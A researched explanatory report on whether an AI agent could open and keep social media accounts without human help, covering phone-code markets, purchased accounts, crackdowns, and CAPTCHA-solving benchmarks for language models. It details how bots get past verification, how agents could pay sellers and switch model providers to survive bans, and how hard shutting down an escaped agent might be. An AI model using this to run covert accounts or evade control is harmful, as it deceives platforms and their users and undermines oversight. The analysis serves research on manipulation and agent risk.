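# Practical barriers to an AI agent keeping social media accounts running without human help

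## What keeping a social media account running involves

Social media platforms expect a person to run each account, or at least to be responsible for it, and their sign-up forms, checks and penalties reflect that. Automated accounts have existed for about as long as the platforms have. For most of that time, a bot was a fixed script that posted what its author had prepared and stopped working when a page changed or an unexpected check appeared. A program built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, adapts better. It can process an unfamiliar form, work out what belongs in each box and try an answer. Whether such a program could open accounts and keep them running for months without human help depends on phone checks, puzzles, identity checks, limits on activity, mass suspensions and the cost of computing.

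### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The model only produces text. A surrounding program finds any command in that text, such as opening a page, saving a file or sending a message, carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next command. The agent's memory is mostly text files that the program loads into the model's input and that the agent can rewrite as it works. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent up, pays for it or supplies what it cannot get itself.

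The best-known example is OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It spread in January 2026 under the name Clawdbot, and changed its name twice in the last week of that month after Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, complained about the trademark. Willison (2026) noted that by 15 February, less than three months after the first line of code, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects that interest them. Early users called it "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), it differs from an ordinary chatbot because it has external tools, memory that lasts from one session to the next, and direct access to the computer's files, command line and web browser. The browser matters most for social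 media because it lets an agent, in principle, use a website as a person does.

An agent built only from these parts would sit idle whenever nobody wrote to it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the timer that OpenClaw and its imitators use to avoid this. At regular intervals, the "heartbeat" wakes the model, which goes through a checklist and acts on anything outstanding, so the agent could answer replies even at four in the morning. At least early on, the feature worked less well than intended. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock and had twenty researchers interact with them over two weeks. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, people initiated most of what the agents did, and the agents kept asking for detailed instructions even after their operators had told them to act on their own. That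 was in February 2026, and both the models and OpenClaw have changed a good deal since.

### The life of an account

Suppose that an agent is to run a single account on a large platform such as X, formerly Twitter. It starts at the sign-up form, which needs an email address, so somebody must already have passed the email provider's own checks. The form may also carry a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or hidden behavioural test meant to tell people from software. Then comes verification. Usually this means phone verification, in which the platform texts a one-time code to a phone number. On some services, or for some features, it means an identity check: a demand for an identity document, often with a live face scan. (Banks call the same thing KYC, for "know your customer".)

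Platforms set rate limits, which cap how many actions an account or program may take in a given time. They also watch for behaviour that looks automated and challenge suspected accounts without warning. X locks such an account until the owner completes a task, such as providing a phone number, and meanwhile leaves it out of other users' follower counts, reposts and likes. X may also stop an account from posting for a period after reports of spam. According to a copy of X's help text on another site, the owner of a locked account can prove ownership by phone, email or reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA, and X then associates the phone number with the account. Using the same number for another account can therefore link the two.

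A platform may suspend an account after a failed challenge or without any challenge. It may act against a single account, or it may change its detection and suspend many within a short time, which is called a ban wave. It may also suspend an account because it shares a device, network, phone number or behaviour with one already banned, which is called a linked-account suspension. The owner can appeal, but the appeal sometimes matters little because a platform may reverse its own mistakes in bulk. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that X reinstated 99% of the accounts affected by one error, after many owners had spent days or weeks on appeals. If the appeal fails, the owner can only replace the account, and the replacement starts with no followers and no history. X's policy bars permanently suspended users from creating new accounts, so a replacement there would violate it.

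The email address, the sign-up CAPTCHA and the first phone code come up once per account. Rate limits apply every day, and challenges, suspensions and computing bills can come at any time. Because challenges recur, even a small risk of failure adds up. A hypothetical agent that meets one challenge a month and has a 90% chance of passing each one would have about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of keeping its account for a year, if the outcomes are independent and a single failure loses the account. With a 99% pass rate, the chance would be about 89%. Both assumptions are crude, since platforms often allow a second attempt and an agent that fails one kind of puzzle will probably fail the same kind again. Still, an agent whose pass rate looks impressive in a single test can soon lose its account, and replacing it means going through sign-up again.

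### Two routes to a platform, and two kinds of account

Software can reach a platform through its official programming interface (API) or through the same website or app that people use. To use the API, a developer registers a program and receives a key, and the program sends structured requests for actions such as publishing a post or fetching replies. The platform can identify which program sent each request, and it can limit requests, charge for them or cancel the key. Moltbook, a forum built for AI agents, offers browsing, posting, commenting and voting through an API. On an ordinary website, the agent controls a browser, clicking and typing as a person would, and the platform has to infer from traffic and behaviour whether a person is there.

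Current products use both routes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products. All five of the browser-based ones worked by clicking, typing and navigating, while 20 of the 30 supported a common standard for connecting to outside tools. Seven published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to verify them, and one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Six mimicked human web traffic. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI is at work. This missing documentation does not prove that the 21 products conceal what they are, and the index does not cover how anyone used them on social media. But the findings do suggest that an agent visiting a website today will often not be identified as AI, whether or not its operator means to hide it.

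A declared account is labelled as automated, while a covert account poses as a person. Much of the difficulty of running a declared account is getting and keeping the platform's permission. The agent needs an API key, must stay within the usage caps and pay the fees that come with it, and must follow any rule the platform has on automated accounts (X has one, for example). Behavioural tests would reveal little, because the platform already knows that software is posting. However, platforms generally want a person or company to be responsible for the program, and an agent with no operator has nobody to name.

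A covert account runs without the platform's permission, so it has to avoid detection. It is fully subject to CAPTCHAs, phone codes, face scans and monitoring for machine-like behaviour for as long as it exists. Covert and declared accounts can both use either the official interface or a browser. Even declared accounts on the large platforms generally start at the ordinary sign-up form, because the official interface can seldom be used to open new accounts. Declaring an account therefore removes some of the later barriers but leaves most of the early ones.

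### What counts as unaided

There are three ways to get past any of these barriers. The agent may do it itself, for example by solving a CAPTCHA from the image on the screen. A paid service may provide phone codes or solved puzzles. Or a human, usually the operator, may lend a phone or log in to fix whatever has broken.

An agent runs an account unaided if the account would keep going after the operator walked away. This means that no operator supplies accounts, money, identity or repairs after the start. Buying a service still counts as unaided if the agent finds the seller and pays for it itself, just as a human business that uses couriers and accountants is still running itself. Many such services have people working behind them, and Zhang and colleagues mention a marketplace where agents can hire people for errands in the physical world.

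If an agent posts every day for three months on an account whose phone number its operator bought, and the operator also pays the model bill, the agent has shown that it can write posts but not that it can sustain an account. The next demand for a new phone number or the next unpaid invoice would end the run unless the operator stepped in again.

It can be hard to tell what an agent did itself from what people did for it, as the email account of one agent in the trial by Shapira and colleagues shows. The researchers wanted the agent, Ash, to set up its own mailbox. Giving it a working browser took considerable time and the help of a separate AI coding assistant. Ash then tried to register for an email account and failed. It searched the web for providers and settled on ProtonMail with the researchers, but it could not finish that registration either, so a person stepped in. Logging in also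 failed, because the browser tool was incompatible with ProtonMail's pages. The group switched to command-line mail programs, again with the coding assistant's help, and a message from Ash arrived the next day. Anyone who received it would have seen an AI with its own email account, although a human had supplied the registration and many of the repairs. Shapira and colleagues also list setting up an email service among the problems that agents occasionally solved on their own, over hours of trial and error, so agents could sometimes do it without help, but not reliably.

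A barrier is routinely passed when several independent actors get past it repeatedly and cheaply. One success is weak evidence of that. An agent that once talked its way through a check may have been lucky or met a badly configured one, and a laboratory result may rest on a copy of a puzzle that no platform still uses. The definition includes cost because an account that earns nothing cannot cover an expensive pass every month. It also matters who passed the barrier, because criminals who buy solutions from others can routinely pass one that still stops most agents working without help.

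### Where an agent runs, and who can stop it

The model, the machine that runs the surrounding program, and the files that hold the agent's instructions and memory can be in different places and belong to different companies. Each company can interrupt the agent in a different way.

Most agents pay a commercial provider for access to a model over the internet. Nearly all the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues depended on one of three model families, GPT, Claude or Gemini. The provider can cut off an agent's access by closing the account used to reach the model. Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service and sign-ups from unsupported locations. A ban leaves the agent's tools and files intact, but the agent can't continue without a model.

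An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so whoever owns the hardware controls it and its developer cannot switch it off. Ash ran on one, Kimi K2.5, as did three of the other five agents in the trial. A large model needs expensive machines, which an agent would have to rent, and the hosting company can shut them down for abuse or non-payment.

The agent may also treat the model as replaceable. The March 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is a set of text files totaling about 50 kilobytes, whereas a large model's files might take up a terabyte. An agent can copy its text files to another server in about a second and continue there with a different company's model. OpenClaw already supports switching models, and its documentation explains how to do so mid-conversation, list fallback models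 in case the preferred one fails, and use models stored on one's own machine. If an agent is set up this way, a ban by one provider may only interrupt its work.

A fallback list does not necessarily make an agent independent of its operator. Each commercial provider on the list normally requires its own account and means of payment, which the operator has usually set up in advance. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses how outsiders could shut down an agent that had slipped out of human control by acting through hosting companies, model providers or the flow of money. It rates the difficulty from simple to very difficult, and the hardest case is an open-weight model on a network that no single company runs. It also notes that someone would first have to notice the agent, which looks from outside like any other small web application. These are an essayist's estimates and are not based on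 tests.

A social media platform such as X can suspend an account regardless of which model writes the posts or where the files are stored. An agent that moves to a new host and model provider still has to log in to its old account or get past the sign-up form for a new one.

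## Phone verification and the trade in codes and ready-made accounts

An AI agent cannot pass phone verification by reasoning alone. The information needed to solve a picture CAPTCHA is on the screen, but a verification code is texted to a phone number. An agent without a number has to get the code from someone whose number can receive it.

Platforms ask for a phone number partly because most people already have one, so the check takes an honest user only a minute. If a platform accepts each number only once, someone who wants a thousand accounts needs a thousand numbers. Numbers ordinarily come with SIM cards, which cost money and, in some countries, require an identity document. Platforms learn little from the check about who is signing up. When it works, it does so because each additional account costs money, so its strength depends on the price of a disposable number.

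### From SIM card to buyer

Sellers have obtained codes in several ways, including through SIM farms, which are equipment holding many SIM cards, used to receive codes or send messages in bulk. *SMS PVA* ("PVA" stands for "phone-verified account"), a study by Dong, Flores and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, traces the trade back to the 2000s, when ordinary people sold codes from their own phones for a small fee and some sellers connected several cheap handsets to a computer. In the 2010s, sellers moved to SIM boxes, devices that hold between 20 and 300 cards each and let a computer use every card as if it were a separate phone. Around 2018, criminal groups began infecting other people's Android phones with software that forwarded incoming codes, so they no longer had to buy hardware or SIM cards. At least one seller used thousands of infected phones.

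The buyer, who sees none of this, chooses a platform and a country, receives a number to enter in the sign-up form, and a moment later receives the code that the platform sent to that number. Sellers offer this through an API as well as a website, so a program can place the order. In the service that Dong and colleagues examined, a number stayed reserved for five minutes. Once a customer had used it on one platform, the seller offered it only for other platforms.

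Codes are so cheap because sellers can reuse the same number for other platforms. Anton Dek, who studies the trade at the University of Cambridge, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the price of the card from the codes in most demand, such as those for Facebook and Telegram, and profit from the rest. If a card costs $5 and yields one code for each of 100 platforms, it adds only five cents to the cost of each code, even if every platform perfectly enforces a limit of one account per number.

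### What a code costs

The best price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in the journal *Science*, introduced it as a daily record of code prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the team identified seventeen sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and built the index from four at any one time, with others in reserve. The analysis covers prices from 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025. (The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* describes a slightly different set-up, with five sellers and 198 regions.)

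A script collects the price and number of codes for sale for each combination of country and platform. The index weights prices by the quantity available, so a large stock of cheap codes counts for more than a few expensive ones. It relies on whatever stock figures sellers choose to list, and it tracks the price of a code, which may not produce a working account.

Worldwide, a code for Meta cost $0.08 on average. "Meta" presumably means Facebook, since Instagram is listed separately. Codes for Instagram and X averaged $0.10, TikTok and LinkedIn $0.11, and Amazon $0.12. Codes for messaging apps cost far more, at $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, called the overall costs "absolutely trivial" in Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). He also suggested that stricter vetting may explain the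 higher prices for messaging apps, and called X "quite lax compared to others".

Prices vary more between countries than between most platforms. Averaged over platforms, a code from a Japanese number cost $4.93 and one from an Australian number $3.24, compared with $0.26 for the United States, $0.10 for the United Kingdom and $0.08 for Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification requirements for buying them. Prices also depend on the combination of country and platform. Reuters found on the index's website that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp but 8 cents for X.

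A phone number's country matters more when other users can see the number. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to a visible phone number, so an account that is meant to look Brazilian needs a Brazilian number. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about American politics without most readers noticing. The team tested this reasoning on 61 national elections between summer 2024 and summer 2025, comparing prices for eight large platforms in the 30 days before each vote. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram codes and 15% for WhatsApp codes, but the team found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers think that influence operations caused the rises by buying local numbers. This is plausible, but the buyers can't be identified from price data.

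Even a 15% rise adds only about 15 cents to the average price of a WhatsApp code. For an agent opening one account on X, the country hardly matters, and the price is negligible compared with almost all its other expenses.

### When the code does not work

Cheap codes don't always work. When the Cambridge researchers bought codes to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big seller and over 90% of the time with another. Dek attributes much of the difference to the kind of number. Many platforms now recognise and refuse the virtual numbers that business telephone services rent out in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary mobile network looks much like any consumer's.

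If a buyer had to pay for every failed attempt and the attempts were independent, a 21% success rate would mean nearly five purchases for each success (1/0.21 ≈ 4.8), so each success with ten-cent codes would cost only about 48 cents. But some platforms also ban the internet address from which a registration failed. An agent working from a single rented server may have only one address, so a few bad codes could leave it unable to sign up at all.

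A working code doesn't guarantee an account either. Reuters reported that a phone-verified account can still be blocked, and WhatsApp told the agency that it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals". *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) gives a better idea of how often such accounts are blocked. It is the latest in a series of experiments by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga. Between September and November 2025, the researchers tested seven platforms, partly by building a program that bought phone codes and email verifications through sellers' APIs and tried to register accounts with no person involved.

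Phone verification did not stop the program from opening accounts on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. Instagram and X typically added a CAPTCHA, which the researchers often passed on to a paid solving service. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automatically created accounts at once, for reasons other than the phone check. The researchers could not automate registration on VKontakte, a Russian network that accepts new users only through its phone app.

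The team also created 28 accounts, four on each platform, using its procedure from earlier years. It had no difficulty on Bluesky, although Bluesky had immediately caught the automated registrations. Facebook blocked the new accounts, YouTube asked for additional phone verification, and TikTok temporarily restricted registration from mobile devices. Two months after the experiment began, Bluesky had removed all four of its accounts and X had removed two of its four, citing inauthentic behaviour. These accounts had received purchased likes and followers, which makes them more conspicuous than accounts that only post.

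YouTube's request for a second verification shows a weakness in one-time codes that the price lists leave out. Unlike someone who signs up with their own phone, a buyer who used a number for five minutes generally can't receive another code on it a month later, since the service that Dong and colleagues studied would not let anyone use the same number twice on one platform. An owner who no longer controls the phone can't use it to prove ownership of a locked X account, for instance. The buyer can purchase another code if the platform accepts a new number, but if it requires the old one, the account is probably lost unless the platform accepts another form of proof. Renting a number for months would avoid the problem, but the buyer would have to keep paying for it.

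### Ready-made accounts

A buyer can skip sign-up by purchasing an account that someone else has registered. The seller has already handled the email address, the CAPTCHA and the phone code, so ready-made accounts are attractive to an agent that fails any of these steps. Accounts for sale range from those registered in bulk a few hours ago to "aged" accounts with years of posts.

New accounts are very cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that, on average across three markets, Instagram accounts cost less than one euro cent and X accounts slightly more than one. These prices are well below the average price of a phone code for the same platforms in the Cambridge data, though the comparison is rough because the two sources used different currencies, periods and averages. The sellers may get their codes at wholesale prices, some of the accounts may never have passed a phone check, or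 the sellers may want to get rid of accounts that won't last.

| Platform | Average price of a phone code (University of Cambridge) | Average price of a ready-made account (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) | Automated sign-up (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) | Bought-in bots removed within five weeks (Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $0.08 | €0.086 | Suspended at once | 39% |
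| Instagram | $0.10 | €0.008 | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA | 22% |
| X | $0.10 | €0.013 | Worked, usually with a CAPTCHA | 82% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | €0.072 | Worked | 4% |
| YouTube | – | €0.067 | Worked | 55% |
| Bluesky | – | €0.116 | Suspended at once | 55% |
| VKontakte | – | €0.715 | Not achieved | 96% |

The last column covers a different set of accounts. The researchers spent €252 on likes, comments, views, shares and followers for their own posts, identified the 30,011 accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later which still existed. On average across the seven platforms, 50.4% no longer existed, compared with about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024. Enforcement has therefore improved a lot, but it varies by platform, with TikTok removing 4% of the accounts and X removing 82%.

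These bots liked posts and followed accounts to order for many customers, which is especially easy to detect. An agent that posts a few times a day would look different, and its odds of keeping an account on X could be much better than 18%. Still, a price of about a cent may be misleading, because a buyer needs a steady supply if most accounts of a given kind disappear within weeks.

Aged accounts are meant to solve this. In an earlier report, NATO StratCom COE contrasted simple bots, which cost a few cents and which buyers expect platforms to block quickly, with elaborate accounts whose long histories make them hard to tell from genuine users. The elaborate accounts could cost up to several hundred euros and often stayed online for years. They also required some direct human control at the time, but a language model might now take over that work, as it can write posts and replies in a consistent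 voice. The price difference suggests that an aged account's history makes up nearly all of its cost.

Buyers can also get accounts that are ready to place advertisements. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought such accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube, at prices in euros rather than cents. They could not find one for X, so they bought an ordinary account and set up advertising by hand. They left out VKontakte because it requires a government-run identity check. They spent €130 on campaigns from the purchased accounts and got 206,234 views and 200 likes. In principle, an agent with a little money could therefore buy an audience for an account with no followers, as long as the account survives the platform's review of its advertisements.

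Buying a ready-made account avoids sign-up but creates other problems. DarkOwl, a company that sells intelligence on criminal markets, points out that the buyer still has to get past two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. If that proof is a code sent to the seller's phone number, the buyer faces a phone check again. A seller who keeps control of the linked email address may also be able to reclaim the account later. Dong and colleagues add that platforms can easily identify accounts from unknown sellers as fraudulent, which they give as one reason buyers switched to fresh codes. A platform that finds a pattern shared by thousands of accounts may remove them all.

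### Raids and SIM-farm laws

Companies and police have tried to shut off the supply. In December 2023, Microsoft used a US court order to seize websites belonging to a group it calls Storm-1152. Microsoft said the group had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale and also sold tools for getting past CAPTCHAs. A Microsoft account can include an email address, which most sign-up forms ask for.

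The largest recent police action targeted the phone numbers. On 10 October 2025, police in Latvia searched 26 premises in an operation with Austria, Estonia, Finland and Europol, the European Union's police agency. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*, quoting Europol, reports that police seized 1,200 SIM boxes, 40,000 active SIM cards and five servers, and links the network to more than 1,700 fraud cases in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia. Police arrested seven people. CyberScoop put the losses at about $5.3 million in Austria and $490,000 in Latvia. The authorities also froze bank accounts and cryptocurrency worth over €700,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025).

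TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* also gives the figure of 49 million accounts, which is about 1,225 for each seized card. The network had presumably used many other cards before the raid, but the ratio is still the sort one would expect if sellers reuse each card across hundreds of platforms, and it shows how much a single farm can supply.

The raid's effect on prices is harder to determine. The Cambridge analysis ends in July 2025, before the raid. For an article published on 11 December, two months after the raid, Reuters checked the index's website and found a US number for X at 8 cents, which hardly suggests a shortage. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues worked from September to November 2025, before and after the raid, and still described manipulation as cheap and easy to buy. They compared the index's lowest code prices in 2025 with those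 in 2024 and found that prices had risen for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, fallen for X and VKontakte, and stayed the same for TikTok. A general loss of supply should have raised them all. A year-on-year comparison could miss a brief spike in October, but such a spike would not stop an agent that can wait a few weeks.

Laws have had a clearer effect on where the numbers come from than on whether people can buy them. In Russia, a ban on registering accounts for third parties led sellers to suspend codes from Russian numbers from September 2025, but they kept offering numbers from other countries, even when they operated from Russia. In April 2025, the United Kingdom became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms. The law had not been implemented when the University of Cambridge described it that December, so the average British price of $0.10 can't show whether it works.

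The high prices in Japan and Australia are the best evidence that regulation can matter. If every country made SIM cards as expensive and as hard to buy anonymously, a code might cost several dollars everywhere, which would hurt an operation running ten thousand accounts much more than an agent that needs one. At present, a buyer who wants a Facebook account can choose a number from a cheaper country, so one country's rules mainly protect services such as WhatsApp, where that country's numbers are worth having. Infected phones weaken even this protection because, as Dong and colleagues note, they gave sellers access to numbers from countries where strict rules had previously kept SIM farms out.

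### Whether an agent could be the customer

People routinely get past phone verification by paying, but that doesn't show whether an AI agent could make the payment itself. The closest thing to a test is CHATTERBOX, a system for studying online scams. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system's language models posed as potential victims on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky and answered scammers who contacted them. Between 7 July and 25 August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts got in touch, and the system held conversations with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44.3 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran for 46 days. At peak use, the language model cost about $2 a day.

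In CHATTERBOX, the models handled most of the conversation but did not set up the accounts. The system automatically generated usernames and passwords for its 37 personas, and a commercial service supplied the phone numbers and verification codes. The researchers created a separate email address for each persona by hand. They do not say that automation had failed, and the program built by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought its email verifications through an API, so the manual work may just have been the quickest way to get 37 addresses. Still, CHATTERBOX is evidence that codes can be bought, but not that an agent can sign up unaided.

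Scammers often wanted to continue on WhatsApp. For those accounts, the researchers bought SIM cards from mobile carriers instead of using one-time codes, put the cards in physical phones and linked each phone to the system by hand. Because phones and cards are costly and awkward to manage, they stopped at eight WhatsApp accounts and gave several personas the same first name so that they could share one. All of the personas named Alex, for example, used a single account that displayed no surname. If a scammer who was already talking to one Alex asked a second Alex to move to WhatsApp, the system had to end the second conversation to avoid exposing both.

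People also approved each new conversation, reviewed it at least every ten messages from the scammer, and confirmed every move to WhatsApp and every request for a selfie. Much of this was an ethical safeguard that the university's review board had considered, so it is weak evidence of what the models could have done alone. The oversight also had a technical reason, because the models were unreliable at triggering such actions themselves and sometimes did so when they should not have. The researchers therefore used fixed rules to detect the requests. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

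Some features of the market would help an agent buy its own codes. Sellers advertise openly, including on YouTube and Facebook, and their APIs have the kind of documentation that language models handle well. The same sellers offer codes for services other than social media that an agent might need. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index covers Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. A code alone will not open a bank account, because banks also check identity documents.

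Payment is less of an obstacle here than in most legal trades if the agent holds cryptocurrency. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that sellers of likes and followers mainly use cryptocurrency, and they paid all ten of their suppliers with it. Sellers of codes may differ. The Cambridge team noticed that Russian and Chinese payment systems are common among the big sellers, which an agent without a bank account or a local phone could find hard to use. In its 2022 experiment, NATO StratCom COE could still pay for manipulation with Visa and Apple Pay, both of which normally lead back to a person's bank account.

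Choosing a seller is harder. The Cambridge researchers suspected four of the ten largest sellers of reselling other people's codes or using virtual numbers, which a buyer cannot easily tell from a website. They had to buy and try codes to discover that success rates differed as widely as 21% and 90%. An agent could run the same test and record the result in its memory files. At ten cents a code, $5 would pay for fifty attempts, enough to tell a 21% seller from a 90% seller with near certainty. However, each failed registration may count against the agent's internet address and damage its standing with the platform. The agent also has no recourse if a seller takes a deposit and delivers nothing. A dishonest seller could put text on its pages to manipulate a language model into paying again or revealing its wallet details.

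An agent can limit its losses on codes by making small purchases. Aged accounts are much riskier, because a single one may cost several hundred euros, the agent can't fully check the account's history before paying, and the seller may take it back after the sale. An agent with little money would do better to buy codes and build up an account slowly, though it would then have to get through the rest of the sign-up form itself. In both the StratCom experiment and CHATTERBOX, software used codes from commercial sellers without difficulty, but people had chosen the sellers and paid them.

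## CAPTCHAs: how often AI agents and paid solvers pass them

In the StratCom experiment, automated sign-ups on Instagram and X usually ran into a CAPTCHA as well as the phone check. An agent's model may be able to solve a CAPTCHA without outside help, unlike the phone check. Published success rates range from zero to 100%, depending on the puzzle, the model and the software that turns the model's output into clicks.

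### The puzzle and the hidden score

Early CAPTCHAs asked visitors to type distorted letters. Machine learning made these easy for software to solve, and most websites moved to another design. *C-FRAME*, a study of six widely used CAPTCHA services by Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 88% of the CAPTCHAs on top websites were "behavioral". These record how the visitor uses the page and may also show a puzzle. The "I'm not a robot" checkbox in Google's reCAPTCHA v2 brings up a grid of pictures only if the recorded behaviour leaves some doubt that the visitor is human. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 (2018) and Cloudflare's Turnstile (2022) never show a puzzle.

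All six services work in much the same way. The website loads the CAPTCHA service's script, which records mouse movements and other actions. When the visitor solves the puzzle or submits the form, the script sends the service a summary of this behaviour and any puzzle answer. The service combines them into a risk score, which can also take account of the browser, the device and the network address. It then returns a token, a string of characters that stands for the score. The website sends the token back to the service to learn the result, so the visitor can't alter the score on the way. If there was a puzzle, the result is usually a pass or fail. Otherwise it may be a number, and the website decides how much risk to accept.

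An agent can therefore select the right pictures and still fail because its movements don't look like a person's or because it connects from a data centre. It usually can't tell why it failed, since the page just shows another puzzle or an error. It may conclude that it misread the pictures and waste its next attempts trying to correct an answer that was right.

### How often models solve the puzzles

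*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first CAPTCHA tests designed for agents. It has 225 interactive puzzles of 20 types, such as adding up dice or turning an object to match a picture. In spring 2025, the best agent solved 40.0% of them, and people solved 93.3%.

Scores were higher on a larger and more recent test of the same 20 types. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 new puzzles and set 4,000 aside for testing. Three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, solved between 49.4% and 69.2% of the test puzzles, compared with 94.1% for two human annotators. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11.4% at first, largely because it submitted an answer to only about a fifth of the puzzles. After being trained on worked examples and then by trial and error, it solved 71.7%, slightly more than the best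 commercial model.

In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with seven types of puzzle. Training raised an open-weight model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%, while GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 59.9%. A general model's poor score may therefore reflect lack of practice more than weak vision. However, each team drew its training and test puzzles from the same generator, which favours the trained model. Both teams have published their trained models.

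In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested their system, Halligan, on 2,600 CAPTCHAs from commercial services, 100 for each of 26 types. Halligan, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 1,577 of them (60.7%). According to the project's web page, more than a quarter of the failures were near misses, such as one wrong letter or a slider a few pixels off. Nearly half occurred when the model compared possible solutions and chose a wrong one, and fewer than 4% came from misunderstanding the instructions.

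Chen and colleagues then tested their trained model on the same 26 types, which it had not seen in training. It solved 100% of one type, 74% of the reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles and 0% of a board-game type, of which Halligan solved 36%. Results varied so much by type that an average over all 26 does little to predict how an agent would do on a particular website.

In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this by weighting each CAPTCHA type by how often a visitor would meet it. They had Claude Sonnet 4 explore the login and sign-up pages of 10,000 popular websites and found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of the sites, including Instagram, YouTube and TikTok. Using estimates of traffic between sites, they calculated that two kinds of picture grid account for about 71% of encounters. On their 1,000 puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best weighted score of any commercial model, 40.2%. It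 solved 64% of the grids with nine pictures but only 15% of those with sixteen squares, where it usually picked most of the right squares but seldom all of them. On six of the 18 types, every agent that used one popular browser-control program scored zero, whatever model it ran on, because the program could not drag objects or click on a particular spot inside an image.

Agents also failed on larger grids in a working Google service. Roundtable, which builds systems for proving that a user is human, ran 75 trials on Google's demonstration page for reCAPTCHA v2. Its undated report, *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, gives pass rates of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5, all models from 2025. The percentages fit 25 trials per model, which would mean Claude passed only one more trial than Gemini. With so few trials, Claude's true pass rate could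 plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%.

Each trial allowed up to five challenges, and agents often lost count and tried more, so success rates were lower per challenge than per trial. Per challenge, they were 23% to 56% on fixed grids, 2% to 21% on grids that replace each picture after a click, and 0% to 2% on grids where an object stretches across several squares. GPT-5 did worst, partly because it reasoned for so long that many challenges expired.

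*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for a general model. It tested eight models on ten types of simulated CAPTCHA in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%, while the weakest model solved 9.4%. Surrounding the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading page content lowered the five leading models' scores by at most 11 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's score did not fall. Making the puzzles themselves harder lowered scores much more, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling to 62% and GPT-5.4 to 37% on harder versions of five types.

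The scores below can't be ranked against each other, because the puzzles and the number of permitted steps differ from test to test.

| Test | Date | Puzzles | Best general model | Best specialised solver | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld* | May 2025 | 225 of 20 types | 40.0% | – | 93.3% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 2025 | 2,600 of 26 types | – | 60.7% | – |
| Roundtable | Undated (2025 models) | 75 trials, reCAPTCHA v2 | 60% | – | – |
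| Chen and colleagues | March 2026 | 1,000 of 7 types | 59.9% | 84.2% | – |
| *HLL*, answers only | June 2026 | 10 types | 90.0% | – | – |
| *MirrorCAPTCHA* | July 2026 | 1,000 of 18 types | 40.2% | 49.6% | – |
| *CaptchaArena* | September 2026 | 4,000 of 20 types | 69.2% | 71.7% | 94.1% |

### Right answers that still fail

These tests mostly check only the answer. *HLL* also has a version of eight of its puzzle types in which the simulator records the agent's actions and rejects a right answer if they don't support it. The simulator checks whether the agent interacted with the page, whether its clicks and drags are plausible, and whether it keeps repeating the same mistake.

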